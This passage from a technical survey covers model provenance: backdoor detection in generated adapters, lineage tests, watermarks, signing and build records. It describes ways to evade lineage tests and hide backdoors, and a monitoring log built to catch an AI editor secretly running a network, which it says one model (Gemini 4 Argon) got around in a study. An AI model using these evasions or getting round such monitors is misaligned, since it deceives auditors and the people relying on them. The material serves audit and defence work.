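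Generated adapters can differ greatly from trained ones in size and spectrum, which could cause both false alarms and misses. A logistic regression detector first converts each statistic to standard deviations from its average in the training data. Suppose adapter sizes in that data average 8.5, with a standard deviation of 2. A SHINE adapter with a size of 209 is then about 100 standard deviations above the average. If the detector's coefficient for size is 0.1, this adds 10 to the total, which is normally enough to flag the adapter whatever its other statistics are. If the coefficient is −0.1, it subtracts 10 and the detector passes the adapter. In both cases, the detector gives the same result for clean and backdoored SHINE adapters.

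Merging can also hide a suspicious spectrum. Suppose the insurer's public adapter has a backdoor and singular values of 8, 1 and 1, and the hypernetwork's adapter has eight singular values of 50 in unrelated directions. The public adapter's concentration is 8/10, or 0.8. The merged adapter has all eleven singular values, so its concentration is 50/410, or 0.12, and the detector would mostly be measuring the hypernetwork's part.

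An edit by a language model can cause the opposite error, a false alarm. Astra's repair of Qwen changed each matrix by a rank-one piece, which has a concentration of 1 and an entropy of 0. A detector that covered those matrices and treated concentration as a sign of a backdoor would give this harmless repair the highest possible suspicion score.

The monitoring method in *Watch the Weights* doesn't use a threshold learned from other adapters, so it may suit generated weights better. But it monitors only the 20 strongest directions in each matrix. Doc-to-LoRA adds 8 directions for every chunk of a document, so a three-chunk manual can add 24. If the hypernetwork's part is much larger than the public adapter's, a backdoor in the public adapter might not be among the 20.

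The obvious remedy is to train detectors on generated adapters. Z-PEFT scored perfectly on AdaLoRA after suitable training, which is encouraging. A hypernetwork makes a clean example in seconds, but poisoned examples are harder to get because someone first has to work out how to backdoor the generator or its inputs.

Khilar's method needs only clean examples for comparison, but a compromised generator could put a backdoor into every adapter, including the supposedly clean ones, and the backdoor would then look normal. Using a different generator for the clean examples would avoid this, but ordinary differences between the two generators could then be much larger than the trace of the backdoor.

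## Working out which model another was derived from

Some weight scans need the base model for comparison, so an auditor who receives a model with no declared parent has to identify its base first. Hugging Face hosts nearly three million model repositories, but publishers can leave the base model field blank. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier measurement in which more than 60% of the models documented no parent. Nobody verifies the entries that publishers fill in.

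Disputes over whether one model was derived from another are hard to settle without a standard test. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of the attention layers in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The correlation for unrelated models is usually between about 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model came from Alibaba's, the group's analysis went offline, and no neutral party could repeat it.

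### Comparing answers

Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a derived model still gives answers similar to its parent's. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) used this similarity to build a provenance test that needs only black-box access, described in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*.

The tester draws short random prompts and avoids those with an obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost any model continues it with "be". The tester gives the same prompts to the suspected child, the candidate parent and several control models, which are unrelated models of a similar kind. For each prompt, only the most likely next token counts. If $f$ is the candidate parent and $g$ the suspected child, their agreement over $T$ prompts is

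$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_j)=g(x_j)\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 when the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. The tester computes the same rate $\mu_i$ between the child and each control, then checks whether $\mu$ is higher than every $\mu_i$ by more than chance would explain. The usual statistic for comparing two rates is

$$z_i = \frac{\mu-\mu_i}{\sqrt{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)/T}}$$

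where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. Each $z_i$ converts to a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the candidate were really no closer to the child than the control is.

Running several comparisons makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance, so the tester applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With $m$ controls, the smallest p-value must be at most $0.05/m$, the next at most $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The tester reports a parent only if every p-value meets its threshold.

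| Compared with the suspected child | Agreements in 1,000 prompts | $z$ | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate parent | 460 | | | |
| Control A | 400 | 2.71 | 0.0034 | 0.05 |
| Control B | 380 | 3.62 | 0.00015 | 0.025 |
| Control C | 310 | 6.89 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.017 |

All three comparisons pass, so the tester reports a parent. If Control A had agreed 430 times, its $z$ would be 1.35 and its p-value 0.09, and the tester would report nothing. With 3,000 prompts and the same rates, $z$ would rise to 2.34 and the p-value would fall to 0.01, which passes. More prompts make a small difference significant, but they can't show that derivation caused it, because the two models may have learned from similar data.

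Nikolić and colleagues collected two sets of models from Hugging Face, one with 10 pretrained and 100 derived models of 1 to 4 billion weights, and one with 57 pretrained and 383 derived models of under a billion. They made the task harder by not naming a suspected parent, so the tester had to pick from all the pretrained models. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the parents it reported were correct (its precision), and it found the parents of 80% to 90% of the derived models (its recall). On the smaller models, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. Using 500 prompts chosen to be more informative gave about the same accuracy as using 3,000 random ones.

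The choice of controls matters more than the number of prompts. With only four random controls, precision was 55% on the larger models and below 10% on the smaller, more varied ones. If every control is a general chatbot, two unrelated coding models can look like parent and child.

Similar behaviour can be misleading evidence of descent. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) report in *Independence Tests for Language Models* that the predictions of CodeLlama-7B, which descends from Llama 2, differ more from Llama 2's than do those of Amber, a model trained independently. In Nikolić and colleagues' data, the true parent was also not the closest model for 7% of the larger derived models and 11% of the smaller ones.

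They also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes attacks on a related method, which uses prompts for which the original model is more likely to output one particular token than another. Attackers who knew the exact prompts and tokens could evade detection completely by fine-tuning, but those who knew only the general method almost always failed. Auditors therefore have good reason to keep their prompts secret.

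### The order of the training data

A model's developer can get much firmer evidence from the order of its training data. Language models memorize recent examples slightly better than older ones, and fine-tuned copies inherit this pattern. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) compute the rank correlation $\rho$ between the position of each of the developer's examples in training and the probability the suspected model assigns to it.

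If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model can't have learned the order, even if it trained on the same documents. This test therefore gives an exact p-value, which the answer-comparison test can't. The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but the test statistic for $n$ examples is about $\rho\sqrt{n}$. With a correlation of 0.01, the statistic is 1 for 10,000 examples, which could easily be chance, and 10 for a million, which chance would produce less than once in $10^{22}$ tries.

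The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo, and the p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases. Three of the fine-tuned Pythia models had p-values above $10^{-5}$, but they had also become much worse at predicting the original training text, with a loss of 4.5 to 5.6 compared with about 3 for their base models. The test also indicated that a widely used Pythia model, whose published documentation says it was trained on data without duplicates, was probably trained on the version with duplicates ($p = 10^{-60}$).

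Few outsiders can run this test, because most developers keep their training data private. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose just part of the training data's order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles, so that a third party could check a claim.

### Matching hidden units

An auditor who has both models' weights can check whether one was derived from the other without any training data. The hidden units in a layer are interchangeable before training, and ordinary training treats them all alike, so there is no reason to expect unit 7 in one model to resemble unit 7 in another that was trained independently. Fine-tuning leaves the units in place, so unit 7 of a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 7 of its parent.

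Zhu and colleagues test whether two models are independent. They compute the cosine similarity between the weights of each unit in one model and each unit in the other, then find the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. If the models are independent, this matching is effectively a random reordering of the units. They measure how closely the matching follows the original order and combine the results from all layers.

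The test covered 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had p-values too small for the computer to represent, below about $10^{-308}$. One of these pairs was Llama 2 and Llemma, a descendant trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, is related to Llama 2 70B.

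A tiny p-value doesn't establish which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. An auditor needs release dates or other records to settle that.

### Disguised and rebuilt models

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder its hidden units, which leaves its outputs unchanged and defeats the test just described. Zhu and colleagues' answer uses the structure of the MLP blocks in many current language models, which compute

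$$D\big(\sigma(Gx)\odot(Ux)\big)$$

Here $G$, $U$ and $D$ are weight matrices, $\sigma$ is a fixed function, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each hidden unit has one row in $G$ and one in $U$. Anyone who reorders the rows of $G$ must reorder the rows of $U$ in the same way, or the wrong entries will be multiplied. The auditor therefore matches the two models' units twice, once by the activations from $G$ and once by those from $U$. The two matchings give the same reordering if one model is a disguised child of the other, and different reorderings if the models are unrelated.

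This version no longer gives an exact p-value, but on 141 unrelated pairs its results were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. The researchers also tried a disguise that takes more compute. They replaced one MLP block at a time in Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2, with a block twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the original. The test still linked Vicuna to Llama 2 in all 32 cases.

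Comparing individual layers can help when a developer has cut a model down or rebuilt it. Meta initialized the layers of its smaller Llama 3.2 models from layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and Zhu and colleagues worked out which layers it had used for each. By contrast, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

Rotation is another disguise. The owner mixes the coordinates of an internal state in one matrix and reverses the mixing in the next. A quarter turn, for example, changes

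$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{into}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\3&0\end{pmatrix}$$

These matrices, read as lists of four numbers, have a cosine similarity of 0. Both still have singular values of 3 and 1, so comparing singular values finds the match.

To compare two models, *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) computes a simple statistic for each weight matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. This gives each model one curve across its layers for each type of matrix, and the paper correlates the two models' curves. On more than 110 pairs of models, this separated three groups fairly well: unrelated models, models of different sizes from the same series, and models with a common base. Three earlier fingerprints, AWM, HuRef and PDF, recognised a common base but could not reliably tell the other two groups apart.

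A moderately high score can therefore mean that two models came from the same company's training recipe, although neither inherited weights from the other. An evader could probably also reshape the curve layer by layer by rescaling the weights instead of rotating them, since doubling one matrix and halving the next can leave a model's output unchanged.

### Searching a repository

Checking one suspected parent is easier than searching thousands. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical 7-billion-weight model instead of the full 15 gigabytes. It samples the same positions in every model, so its records of different models are comparable. It combines four kinds of evidence, including singular values. For each of 13 derived models, it picked the right parent from eight candidates. It raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs, but that is too few pairs to establish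 a very low false-alarm rate.

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) defines the larger task of reconstructing whole families of models from their weights alone. The software first groups models that share a base, then works out which model descends from which within each group. The paper assumes that all models in a family have the same architecture and that each one except the base has exactly one parent. A merged model has several parents, so no such tree can describe it correctly.

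### Finding the parents of a merge

The insurer could not split its adapter into parts from the total alone. Someone who also has the candidates' weights can work out how much each one contributed with ordinary algebra. Suppose two weights are (1.0, 2.0) in the base model, (1.4, 2.0) in candidate A and (1.0, 1.8) in candidate B. If the merged model has (1.2, 1.95), it differs from the base by (0.2, −0.05), which is half of A's change plus a quarter of B's.

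Bin Adil and Aamir estimate the proportions in which models were merged, using least squares on about half a million sampled weights for each type of matrix. They work with differences from the base model because the raw weights of related models are almost identical, which makes a direct fit unstable. For Monarch-7B, whose author had published the recipe, they recovered proportions of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, compared with true values of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. For another merge, they recovered how the proportions changed from layer to layer.

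The method can only divide a model among the candidates it is given. When the list included a model's grandparents but not its real parent, the fit assigned a share of 0.44 to one grandparent. The tool did not classify the result as a merge, but the proportions alone would have misled a reader. The answer-comparison test requires one candidate to beat all the others, so it could easily produce no result for an equal merge of two candidates.

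The insurer might find the public adapter on the internet and estimate its share, $\lambda_2$. But adapters from the hypernetwork SHINE can have about 25 times the norm of fine-tuned ones. If the two adapters had a cosine similarity of only 0.01, and the vendor had added the hypernetwork's adapter at full strength, the estimate of $\lambda_2$ would be off by about 0.25. Regenerating the hypernetwork's adapter and including it as a candidate would remove this error.

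### Distilled models and models with no parent

Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student inherits no weights, so comparing the two models' weights finds no link. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent by definition, because they ask only whether two models started from the same random weights. A student may still answer like its teacher, so the answer-comparison test could report the teacher as a parent. That might be the desired result in a licence dispute, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude from it that the two models shared weights.

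A network that a language model wrote from scratch, such as GPT-6 Astra's Breakout player, has no parent. The hidden-unit test is still valid for it, because only one of the two models has to come from ordinary training, and the test should find no match. An auditor would get the same result from a model trained from scratch, a distilled model, or a child whose parent was missing from the database, so "no match" is not evidence that a vendor trained the model itself.

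### Watermarks from earlier contributors

Contributors who expect disputes can mark a model in advance. *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017) added a term to the training loss that pushed certain sums of weights above or below zero, and each sum recorded one bit. Zhang, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *LineageMark*, adapt the idea to a chain of contributors. Each has a secret key that selects groups of weights and gives every weight $w_j$ in a group a sign $\phi_j$ of +1 or −1. The bit is 1 if

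$$z = \sum_j \phi_j w_j$$

is positive and 0 otherwise. To write a 1, the software nudges the weights until $z$ is at least 0.5. If three weights are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3 and their signs are +, − and −, then $z$ starts at 0, and each weight has to move by about 0.17. Real groups are much larger, so each weight moves less.

The researchers put four 32-bit marks into language models with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights, fully fine-tuning the models between marks. They recovered every bit of every mark. Rounding the weights to 4 bits left more than 90% of the marks' bits readable, but fine-tuning with a very high learning rate reduced that to 78%. Guessing would get 50% right.

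The software accepts a claim if at least 75% of the bits match. A wrong key matches at least 24 of 32 bits by chance about 0.35% of the time, which is consistent with the single false acceptance in 200 trials. Longer marks would fix this, and the researchers recovered one of 512 bits. However, the marks don't record the order of contributions, and someone who did no useful work could download a model, add a mark and republish it.

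Other fingerprinting methods train the model on a secret question and answer, so the owner needs only black-box access to check for it. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* warns that such pairs often disappear after fine-tuning or rounding the weights. It proposes instead a faint statistical pattern across all the model's replies on a broad subject or in a particular language, such as French.

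### Finding the generator

These tests can identify the base model under the insurer's adapter, but they would give the same answer whichever hypernetwork made the adapter. Nobody appears to have published a method that attributes ordinary generated weights to their generator. *W2T* (2026), a study of reading adapters from their weights, mentions attributing other people's adapters only as a possible later use, and says such tools should not give definitive judgements.

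Generators trained on finished networks are a partial exception, because the four that Zeng and colleagues tested mostly copied or blended their training networks. A lineage test on a copy would identify the original as the parent. This would point to the generator's training collection, but it might not identify the generator, because two generators trained on the same collection could produce the same copy.

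Hypernetworks learn from task performance, as Han and colleagues explain, so the weights they produce may not come from any original model. They could still leave recognisable traces, such as the fixed matrices that the compiler in *Program-as-Weights* mixes, or the large change that SHINE's adapters have in common. If the rest of each SHINE adapter is unrelated to the others, their average cosine of 0.888 implies that each has a cosine of about $\sqrt{0.888}$, or 0.94, with the shared part. The same calculation gives 0.38 for Doc-to-LoRA and 0.03 for adapters fine-tuned on single passages. An auditor could therefore compare an unknown adapter with the shared part of each known generator's adapters. Nobody has tested this proposal against different versions of one generator, or against a vendor who subtracts the shared part to hide the source.

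Edits by language models seem even harder to attribute, because ordinary software can make very similar edits, as Barry showed with Qwen. Very large, sparse weights may be a sign that a program or a language model wrote a network, but they don't show which one.

*Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a watermark from a generator. It trains a hypernetwork to read a description of a trigger and a response, such as a customer's identity code, and output an adapter that teaches the pair to a language model. A company could give every customer a differently marked copy without a training run for each. On 15 models with up to 7 billion weights, at least 96% of 300 new descriptions moved the reply significantly closer to the intended one, a looser standard than an exact match. Most of the marks survived later fine-tuning.

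The operator chooses whether to add any of these marks, and an adapter generated without one has no signature. A vendor could instead build a keyed mark like LineageMark's into everything its generator produces, though a dishonest vendor would have no reason to. The mark would have to go into the product $BA$, because anyone could scramble a mark in $B$ or $A$ alone without changing what the adapter does.

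### Why a known parent is not enough

If a company knows which base model each of its models was derived from, it can work out which ones may have inherited a flaw that an audit finds in a base. An auditor who has the base's weights can also isolate what changed in the derived model. But the base's good reputation is little evidence that those changes can be trusted.

Lineage tests work because small changes to the weights barely affect them, but a small change can be enough to add a backdoor. Bin Adil and Aamir found a cosine similarity of 0.9998 between Llama 2 7B and Nous-Hermes, a fine-tuned version of it, and their tool mistook Nous-Hermes for a compressed copy. That similarity corresponds to a change about 2% as large as the original weights. Astra's edit transformed Qwen's answers by changing only 0.016% of the model's weights.

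Prompt2Fingerprint uses a hypernetwork to write adapters that make a model produce a customer code in response to a trigger. This is technically a backdoor, and the paper warns that people could use the method to implant malicious behaviour. It is also the most direct evidence so far that a hypernetwork can write a working backdoor on request. A harmful adapter made this way would leave nearly all of the base model intact, so a lineage test on the combined model would correctly identify a reputable parent despite the backdoor.

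## Signed records of how a model was made

Lineage tests can often identify a model's base, but no published method identifies the hypernetwork that made an adapter. The insurer's vendor already has this information and could record it while working. The insurer would then need to know whether anyone has altered the record, who wrote it, and how much of it depends on the vendor's word.

### Hashes, signatures and public logs

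Suppose the vendor delivers the adapter as two files, one with the weights and a small one with settings such as the rank and the scaling constant $\alpha$. The vendor publishes a hash of each file, using a function such as SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. But an attacker who can replace the files on a website can usually also replace the hashes posted beside them.

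To deal with this, the vendor puts both hashes in a list, called a manifest, and signs it with its private key. The insurer can then check the digital signature with the matching public key. The manifest also has to cover the settings file, because doubling $\alpha$ doubles the adapter's effect without changing any stored weight. That could be enough to activate a backdoor that a small merging coefficient had kept dormant.

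*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) standard format for such manifests. A single signature covers all of a model's files and is stored in a separate file, so it works with any model format.

Private keys sometimes leak, and a thief can use them to sign anything. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, reduces this risk by using temporary keys. The signer logs in with an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate that ties a new key to that account. As *Sentry* (2025) explains, Sigstore also records identities and signatures in a transparency log, a public list that anyone can add to and where changes to existing entries can be detected.

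Such logs usually arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one remains. For four entries with hashes $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the final hash, or root, is

$$R = H\big(H(a,b),\,H(c,d)\big)$$

To prove that $c$ is in the log, the operator supplies $d$ and $H(a,b)$, and the insurer recomputes $R$. For a log with a million entries, this proof needs only about 20 hashes. If the operator later changed an entry, the root would no longer match the copies that other people had kept. An entry proves that the signed statement existed by a certain time, although the adapter could be much older.

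### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment isolates a program from everything else on the computer, including the operator's own software. The processor hashes the program's code as it loads and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The insurer can compare that hash with the hash of the code it expected. If the code also hashes its inputs and outputs, the signed report can connect the manuals and the hypernetwork to the adapter.

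| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file has the same bytes as the one somebody hashed | Who made the file, and how |
| Signature | The holder of a certain key signed those bytes | Whether the signer's statements are true |
| Log entry | The signed statement existed by a certain time | When the vendor made the adapter, and how many others it discarded |
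| Hardware report | The processor loaded certain code | Whether the code and its inputs were sound |

### What depends on the signer's word

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim gives a model's hash, a provenance claim gives the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim gives a property such as a test score. Each claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A".

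A valid signature does not make a claim true. The vendor could sign a statement that it used only the insurer's manuals when it had also used something else, and the signature would still verify. CoSAI's remedy is for customers who discover a false claim to trust the signer less. This gives a company with a reputation a reason to be honest, but it does little to deter someone who can open a new account.

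If the vendor signs an adapter only at publication, an employee could change the weights before then, and the signature would cover the changed version. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication.

Changes to a model's architecture, compiler or hardware can also alter its behaviour without changing its weights, so *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) argues that provenance must cover those as well.

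### Atlas

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, February 2025) combines all four kinds of evidence in one system. It divides a model's production into steps, each of which turns some artifacts (datasets, code, settings or weights) into others.

To fill the insurer's order, the vendor would first generate the adapter. A program called the attestation client runs beside the vendor's software and hashes the manuals, the hypernetwork and the base model. It uses a verification service to check each hash against its expected value. The hypernetwork then runs in a trusted execution environment while the client records the settings and operations. The client hashes the finished adapter, adds that hash to the record and signs the whole record with a key from the trusted environment.

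The second step, the merge, gets its own record, which includes the hash of the first record. Nobody can later substitute a different first record without breaking this link. The client sends the records to a transparency log, which the researchers built by extending Sigstore's. They adapted the record format from C2PA, which photographers and news organisations use to show where an image came from and how it was edited.

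To check the result, customers or services acting for them first confirm that the expected parties signed the records and that the files have the expected hashes. They then check the hardware reports to see whether the declared software ran. Finally, they follow the links back from step to step, as far as the customer's policy requires.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested a prototype by fine-tuning the language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. Recording added less than 8% overhead to training. Checking took longer for larger models, but saving earlier results and running checks in parallel cut the time by up to half. The researchers call these measurements preliminary. The measurements are also a poor guide to the overhead for hypernetworks, because a fixed delay that hardly matters in a long training run could be large compared with the second or less it takes to generate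 an adapter.

Atlas assumes that the hardware has no known flaws, the log works correctly and the verifier is honest. It does not cover physical attacks on the machine or attacks that infer secrets from signs such as timing. Its support for graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training large models, was incomplete.

Spoczynski and colleagues leave systems made of several models to future work, including how to preserve provenance when someone combines models. The insurer's merge is such a case. A merge record could list two input adapters, since Atlas already links each output to all its verified inputs. But the public adapter would probably have no record of its own, so its history would begin when the vendor downloaded it. If its author had poisoned it before then, Atlas would record the merge accurately without showing that the adapter was poisoned.

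### When people run a different file from the signed one

A signature stops applying as soon as someone converts the model. Many people run language models in a quantized form, with each weight rounded to about 4 bits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that offer models in GGUF, a common format for quantized models. Of the 198 that had a usable file, none recorded enough information for an outsider to reproduce that file exactly.

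The software environment was the information most often missing. GGUF has no field for it, and only 19 of the 198 descriptions gave even the version of the quantization program. The inputs (the original weights and any calibration data) were easier to find and were available for 148 repositories.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight quantized files from four repositories whose publishers had disclosed their inputs. The published information was not enough to reproduce any of the files in the most popular 4-bit format. When the researchers also supplied a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact rounding recipe for each matrix, they reproduced seven of the eight files on x86 processors and five on ARM.

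A compiler setting determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it computes $a\times b+c$. For example, with three significant digits, a processor computing $1.11\times1.11-1.23$ gets 0 if it rounds the product, 1.2321, to 1.23 before subtracting, and 0.0021 if it rounds only at the end. Such differences can change how the program rounds a whole block of weights. A different setting gave identical files on all the tested machines and made the model only 0.06% worse by a standard measure of text prediction.

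Signing the quantized file as well would show who published it, but not that it came from the signed original. Liu and Tsai recommend a signed manifest that links the original weights, the recipe, the calibration data, the software environment and other parts such as the tokenizer. The calibration data needs to be saved as a file with its own hash, because recomputing it gave a different result.

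They also tested whether a verifier could accept small differences instead of an exact match. Random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass for ordinary rounding differences, and their statistical test also missed a targeted change to the model's token table. The insurer faces the same problem if it regenerates the hypernetwork's adapter on a different machine and allows for small differences.

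### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists a program's components. Two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI models and datasets. SLSA, a framework for securing software builds, has a related format for recording how a file was built and from what.

These formats can describe most of the insurer's case. An SLSA statement lists the builder, the parameters and the dependencies, so it could include the vendor's service, the manuals, the hypernetwork, the base model and the public adapter. CycloneDX allows a component to have several ancestors and a list of patches, so it can record both parents of a merge as ancestors and an edit script as a patch. SPDX can record that one item descends from another, or that a process had certain inputs and used a certain tool.

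None of them appears to have standard fields for merging coefficients, for the places where software split a document, or for the number of outputs a vendor discarded. The vendor could put these in custom fields, but other companies' software would not be able to check them. The OpenSSF signing format also has a section for custom fields, but it was not yet supported in June 2025. Its developers planned to add training data sources and the hardware used.

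In an Internet-Draft, a proposal for a technical standard, Sharif objects that SPDX and CycloneDX describe a model's lineage without verifying it cryptographically. The draft proposes a chain of signed statements from the training data to the model's output. This would make later changes to the history detectable, but it wouldn't guarantee that the statements were true when they were signed.

Often nobody enters any information. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to generate CycloneDX documents for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was 69.

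| Information | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25.4% |
| Known technical limitations | 16.7% |
| A description with real content | 0.2% |
| Information about training | 0% |

The last row may reflect the tool as well as the publishers, since a field that is empty for all 97,940 models suggests that the tool never fills it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information could affect such results. Even a perfect tool could only reorganise what publishers had already written. AIBoMGen, another system they describe, instead creates and signs the document during training, when the software can record the datasets and environment directly.

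### Signing on model hubs

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs just before publication, so the signature protects the download but does not cover what happened during training. For example, the signature on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 shows that NVIDIA published those files, but it is not a statement by Meta about how it trained the model.

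Google prototyped a more automatic approach on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and data. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes how the site signs each model during upload under the uploader's account and records the event in Sigstore's log. This would make it harder for an impostor to publish a model under Meta's name, but it would not show that the uploaded weights were the ones that came out of training. OpenSSF identifies this gap on both Kaggle and Hugging Face.

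IBM signs models in its Granite family through Sigstore, but IBM's *Signature verification* still describes the feature as experimental. These examples are mostly complete models from large companies. The insurer's public adapter came from a stranger, and the insurer would learn little even from a valid signature from the stranger's account.

### Recording an editing session

When a language model edits weights, the record should cover what it looked at and ran as well as what it changed. The benchmark WeightBench shows how to do this. Its software stores events in a hash chain, in which each entry depends on the one before:

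$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\,e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the $i$th event and $h_i$ is its hash. If someone altered the third of 100 events, the third hash and all 97 later ones would change. A person who controlled the whole log could recompute all of these hashes, so a vendor using this method should promptly send the latest hash to a public log or to its customer.

The events include every permitted run of the network, every probe of its behaviour and every alarm from the software that enforces the rules. To detect hidden runs, the software counts the arithmetic that the editor performs on the weights. Multiplying an $m$ by $k$ matrix by a $k$ by $n$ matrix counts as $2mkn$ operations. The software also tracks where the numbers go, because legitimate analysis of a matrix can take more arithmetic than running the network, so a total alone is not enough to detect a run. It raises an alarm when the editor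 multiplies data by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another matrix, since this is how a network runs.

Marasini and colleagues tested the system with 29 cheating scripts and 30 honest ones, running each three times. It flagged 28 of the cheating scripts every time and never flagged an honest one. The remaining cheating script raised no flag, but the restrictions on the editor's computer blocked it. These are good results, but the developers wrote the cheating scripts themselves. A capable editor may find other ways around the rules, as Gemini 4 Argon did in Skianis and Likas's study.

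The chain records how the editor worked. To record the edit itself, the vendor also needs the script that made the change and hashes of the weights before and after.

### A record for the insurer's adapter

The following record covers the vendor's whole order. The coefficients are invented for the example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Delivered files | Names and hashes of the adapter and its settings file |
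| Base model | Publisher, version, and hashes of all its files |
| Generator | Hypernetwork's name and version, hashes of its weights and code, and who keeps a copy |
| Generator's training | Datasets and other models used, or "unknown" |
| Generator's input | Hashes of the original manuals and of the exact text the hypernetwork received |
| Generation settings | Everything else needed to regenerate the adapter, including any seed |
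| Generated adapter | Hash before merging |
| Public adapter | Repository, revision, hash, uploader's signature if any; training data "unknown" |
| Merge | Task arithmetic, $\lambda_1 = 1$, $\lambda_2 = 0.5$; hash of the script and of the result |
| Edit | GPT-6 Astra, its instructions, the session log, and the hash of the final script |
| Attempts | Number of adapters generated, merges tried and editing sessions run, including discarded ones |
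| Later conversions | Rounding or compression, with the recipe, calibration data and software environment |
| Tests | Name, version and result of each test on the delivered files, and who ran it |
| Hardware reports | Which steps ran in a trusted environment, with the signed reports |
| Signature | Vendor's identity, certificate and log entry |

The insurer can check some of these entries alone. It has the delivered files, the base model and its own original manuals, and it can download the public adapter unless the stranger has removed it. To check the merge, it also needs the generated adapter from the vendor, because a file can't be recovered from its hash. The vendor should therefore keep or deliver the intermediate files, including the merged weights from just before the edit.

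Other entries depend mainly on the vendor's honesty. The number of attempts is the hardest to verify, since a vendor can run extra sessions on a computer that keeps no log. Trusted hardware could count only the attempts made inside it. Publishing a log entry before each session begins would at least stop a vendor from presenting the best of several logged sessions as the only one.

"Unknown" is a useful entry in such a record because it shows the insurer that nobody has established what data the public adapter was trained on, whereas a blank field could also mean that someone forgot to fill it in.

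The hash of a long confidential manual reveals nothing practical about its text, but anyone can work out a short confidential input by hashing every possibility and looking for a match. If a generator takes ten on-or-off policy switches, for example, there are only 1,024 settings to try. The vendor can prevent such guessing by adding a long secret random number to the input before hashing it, and giving that number only to people entitled to check.

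### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) address when someone who modifies a general-purpose model also becomes a provider.

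The test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. The guidelines use one third of the original model's training compute as an indicative threshold. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations if that model poses systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ if it does not.

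The insurer's vendor would fall far below the threshold. Suppose the base model has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By a common estimate of six operations per weight and token, training took $7.2\times10^{23}$ operations, so the threshold, a third of that, is $2.4\times10^{23}$. Running the model once over a manual of 3,000 tokens takes about two operations per weight and token, or $4.8\times10^{13}$ in total. Even if generating the adapter took 100 times as much, it would use a fifty-millionth of the threshold, and merging and editing would add little.

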